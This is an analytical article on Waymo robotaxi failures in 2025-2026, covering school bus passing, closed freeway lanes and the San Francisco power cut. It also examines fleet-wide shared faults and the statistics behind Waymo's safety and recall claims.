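Most of the fleet had the new release by mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Engineers noticed in October that cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a fix, which reached every affected car by 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had occurred.

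The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during pick-up and drop-off, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether it would. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

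The violations continued on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, notes that six vehicles passed the bus. The other five were passenger cars driven by people.

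This violation had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The car had detected that it needed help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Austin reported another case two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

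On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the November 2025 fix.

The fix may have had an effect even though most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer. NHTSA has not made its total public, but suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the monthly number fell from ten to three. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026). However, schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation.

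The continuing incidents undermine Waymo's reason for refusing the Austin district's request. The company was confident in the update within weeks of installing it, before it could have had much evidence of how the cars behaved around real school buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The following spring, its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April of cars driving past ramp closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

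Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade, who rode in one of the cars in May, told the New York Times that it swerved through cones and accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane, passing workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the button for support, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

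The company took its cars off freeways, then updated them to recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow down when a car might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, with at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo made another update on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department also cited a car that had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway police hold back traffic.

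Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It resulted from a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November.

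In January, California's Public Utilities Commission asked whether a company that changes where its cars operate, for example by adding freeways, should have to file a new 30-day attestation. The attestation was originally meant to ensure that a fleet had driven in California before it carried passengers. Waymo (2026) opposed the idea because its vehicles already had experience on the road.

The closed lanes show that experience on city streets is weak evidence about freeways. But the first case in the July filing came about five months after public freeway rides began, so another 30 days of driving would probably not have revealed the problem. Deliberately testing the cars against many kinds of lane closure would be a better check.

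### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's filing records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary traffic jams. A total of 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The New York Times later wrote, incorrectly, that nearly 1,600 Waymo cars froze for at least two minutes. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly gives the figure as the number of stops.

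The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. From about 5 p.m., the cars sent far more requests than usual, and replies slowed.

A queue like this can grow very quickly. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars send 15 a minute, each gets a prompt reply. If that doubles to 30, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait half an hour for a reply.

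Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. No comparable power cut appears to have tested these changes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo wouldn't disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

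Help was also short on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and agreed to limit where people could order its cars. Cars still stalled in the traffic, and some ran out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to reach them, and clearing the cars took two hours.

### One program in every car

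Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. If 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of mishandling a dark traffic light, about ten will mishandle it, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If one program drives all 1,000 cars and has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it mishandle dark lights, the expected number of failures is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A city can cope with ten stalled cars much more easily than with 1,000.

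A real fleet falls between these extremes, because a shared fault causes trouble only for cars that meet the conditions that trigger it. The school bus fault was in one software release and affected every car that ran it. Of the 13 spring entries into freeway construction zones, 12 happened on two days, because several cars came to the same closures and treated them the same way. During the power cut, the cars also depended on the same remote workers. Another company, Apollo Go, had the same problem in April 2026, when more than a hundred of its driverless cars stopped in traffic at once in Wuhan, China.

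Shared software also makes a company's evidence weaker than it looks. The 13 entries are closer to three independent observations than 13, and clean trips past the same roadworks aren't independent trials for the 3/*n* rule.

A fix can reach every car quickly. Waymo's school bus update took 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 drivers in that time. Companies can also limit the damage from a bad release by trying each new one on a few cars first. Waymo installs its releases in stages, but its first known school bus case came after most of the fleet had the August release. Small trials are much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones.

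Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, according to a headline in Claims Journal. A bad software release to a fleet of that size would reach more than four times as many cars as one in November 2026.

### The crash record

Waymo says its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a figure that Trujillo cited to the New York Times. How much confidence it deserves depends partly on how many crashes it comes from. Several combinations would give about 94%:

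| Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Serious crashes by robotaxis | Reduction | 95% range for the true reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 94% | 67% to over 99% |
| 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| 100 | 6 | 94% | 87% to 98% |

These are examples, not Waymo's numbers, and they treat the human rate as known exactly. Even the smallest sample would be good evidence that the robotaxis crash much less. A bias in the comparison would matter more than chance. The human drivers have to be on similar roads at similar times, and both sides have to count crashes the same way. Consistent counting is easier for serious crashes than for minor ones, which people often don't report. Waymo also calculates the figure itself and has an interest in the result.

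An average over all of Waymo's driving can hide differences between places and types of road. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025 and stopped twice in 2026, so most of the miles probably come from slower streets. They also come from many versions of the software, and the school bus fault shows that a new version can be worse than the old one in some situations.

The failures described above would hardly change the 94% figure. No car hit anyone in the school bus cases in Waymo's recall or in the closed freeway lanes, and blocking an ambulance doesn't count as a crash. Driving past road workers at highway speed counts only if the car hits someone. Waymo's cars have also been in collisions, including one with a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Two federal agencies are investigating that collision.

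Claims about deaths need much more driving, at least 275 million miles by Kalra and Paddock's calculation for RAND, the research organisation. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of having no deaths is *e* raised to the power of minus the expected number:

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of no deaths anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.09 | 34% |
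| 200 million | 2.18 | 11% |
| 275 million | 3.00 | 5% |

In December 2025 Waymo said its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so a record with no deaths would be weak evidence that the cars are safer. By May 2026 The Next Web described a record over "hundreds of millions of miles", which might be enough for the simplest version of RAND's test.

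Each death raises the distance a fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than people, to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Someone also has to decide whether to count a death that another driver caused. The death rate that RAND used for human drivers covers all American roads, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities, so a fair test would need a rate for similar roads. Waymo can support a claim about serious injuries much sooner because they are far more common than deaths.

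### Whether reliability fell or exposure rose

The New York Times counted three Waymo recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, and three in the 22 months before that. The fleet was much larger in the later period. Drawing straight lines between the vehicle counts in federal documents gives a rough total of vehicle-months, where one car in the fleet for one month counts as one:

| Period | Recalls | Vehicle-months | Vehicle-months per recall |
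|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to early December 2025 | 3 | about 25,000 | about 8,000 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | 3 | about 29,000 | about 10,000 |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | 5 | about 43,000 | about 9,000 |

Recalls went from one every seven months to one every two or three months. The rate per car fell slightly up to August, but the two recalls in November reversed most of that drop. The estimates are too rough, and the recalls too few, to show any real change in the rate per car.

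Recalls are also a poor measure of failure. One Waymo recall followed a single flooded car, another followed 13 entries into construction zones, and the power cut led to none. Waymo's safety board decided to file the school bus, flood and construction zone recalls, so a more cautious company could have more recalls with the same cars. Waymo's spokesperson, Sandy Karp, describes the recent recalls as proactive. Dividing recalls by the number of cars isn't quite right either, since a fault in shared software needs only one recall whether 400 cars have it or 4,000.

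The causes of the four failures are more informative:

| Failure | What had changed |
|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Probably not the cars. The recall covers software going back to 2022, and wider use exposed the fault |
| School buses | A new release made the cars worse |
| Closed freeway lanes | The cars had begun carrying the public on a new type of road |
| Power cut | The fleet had outgrown a procedure designed for fewer cars |

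Only the school bus fault was clearly a decline in the cars' own reliability. More exposure explains the flood incidents, and new conditions probably explain most of the freeway incidents. During the power cut, each car was as cautious as before but less likely to get a prompt answer, because so many others were sending requests. Growth itself made the service less reliable, and a test of one car, or of 50, wouldn't have shown this.

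Karp says the rate of edge cases, the unusual situations that developers didn't prepare the cars for, is falling as the company expands. That could well be true even though the public hears about more of them, because the fleet has grown so much. But Karp gave the New York Times no figures for the number of edge cases or the miles driven, and the repeated freeway incidents are a reason to ask for those figures by type of road.

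### Whether the cars recognise unfamiliar situations

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thinks the cars often fail to detect that they are in trouble, so they don't request help. He told the New York Times that in unfamiliar situations the technology is "prone to overconfidence and spectacularly stupid failure". This is a calibration problem, as it was with the agents that reported high confidence in tasks they had failed. Koopman also says Waymo has responded by handing difficult situations to remote workers instead of solving the underlying problem.

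Only some of the four failures support the first part of this view. The freeway cases fit it best, because some cars drove into construction zones without recognising them. The flooded car in San Antonio did detect the danger but responded too weakly. During the power cut, the cars requested more help than the company could give, and in Austin in January the car's question was the right one. Cars that requested help more readily would do better on freeways but would have made the problem during the power cut worse.

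Koopman's point about remote workers has better support. Waymo's remedy for the spring freeway incidents included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. A remote worker can prevent an accident when one car is in trouble, but can also make mistakes, as in Austin. A storm or power cut can also put hundreds of cars in trouble at once.

Trujillo says Waymo's aim is for its cars to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". Other experts dispute how many of these situations are edge cases. Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that Waymo's failures were foreseeable, since large crowds are normal in a big city. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, made a similar complaint in July about cars that get in the way of police, firefighters and paramedics, writing that emergency scenes are not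 rare.

They have a good case. Storms, roadworks and school buses are part of ordinary driving, and a developer can list them before entering a city. It is much harder to foresee which combination will cause a failure. For example, after a change to the cars' predictions, a rule against blocking buses led the cars to drive past them.
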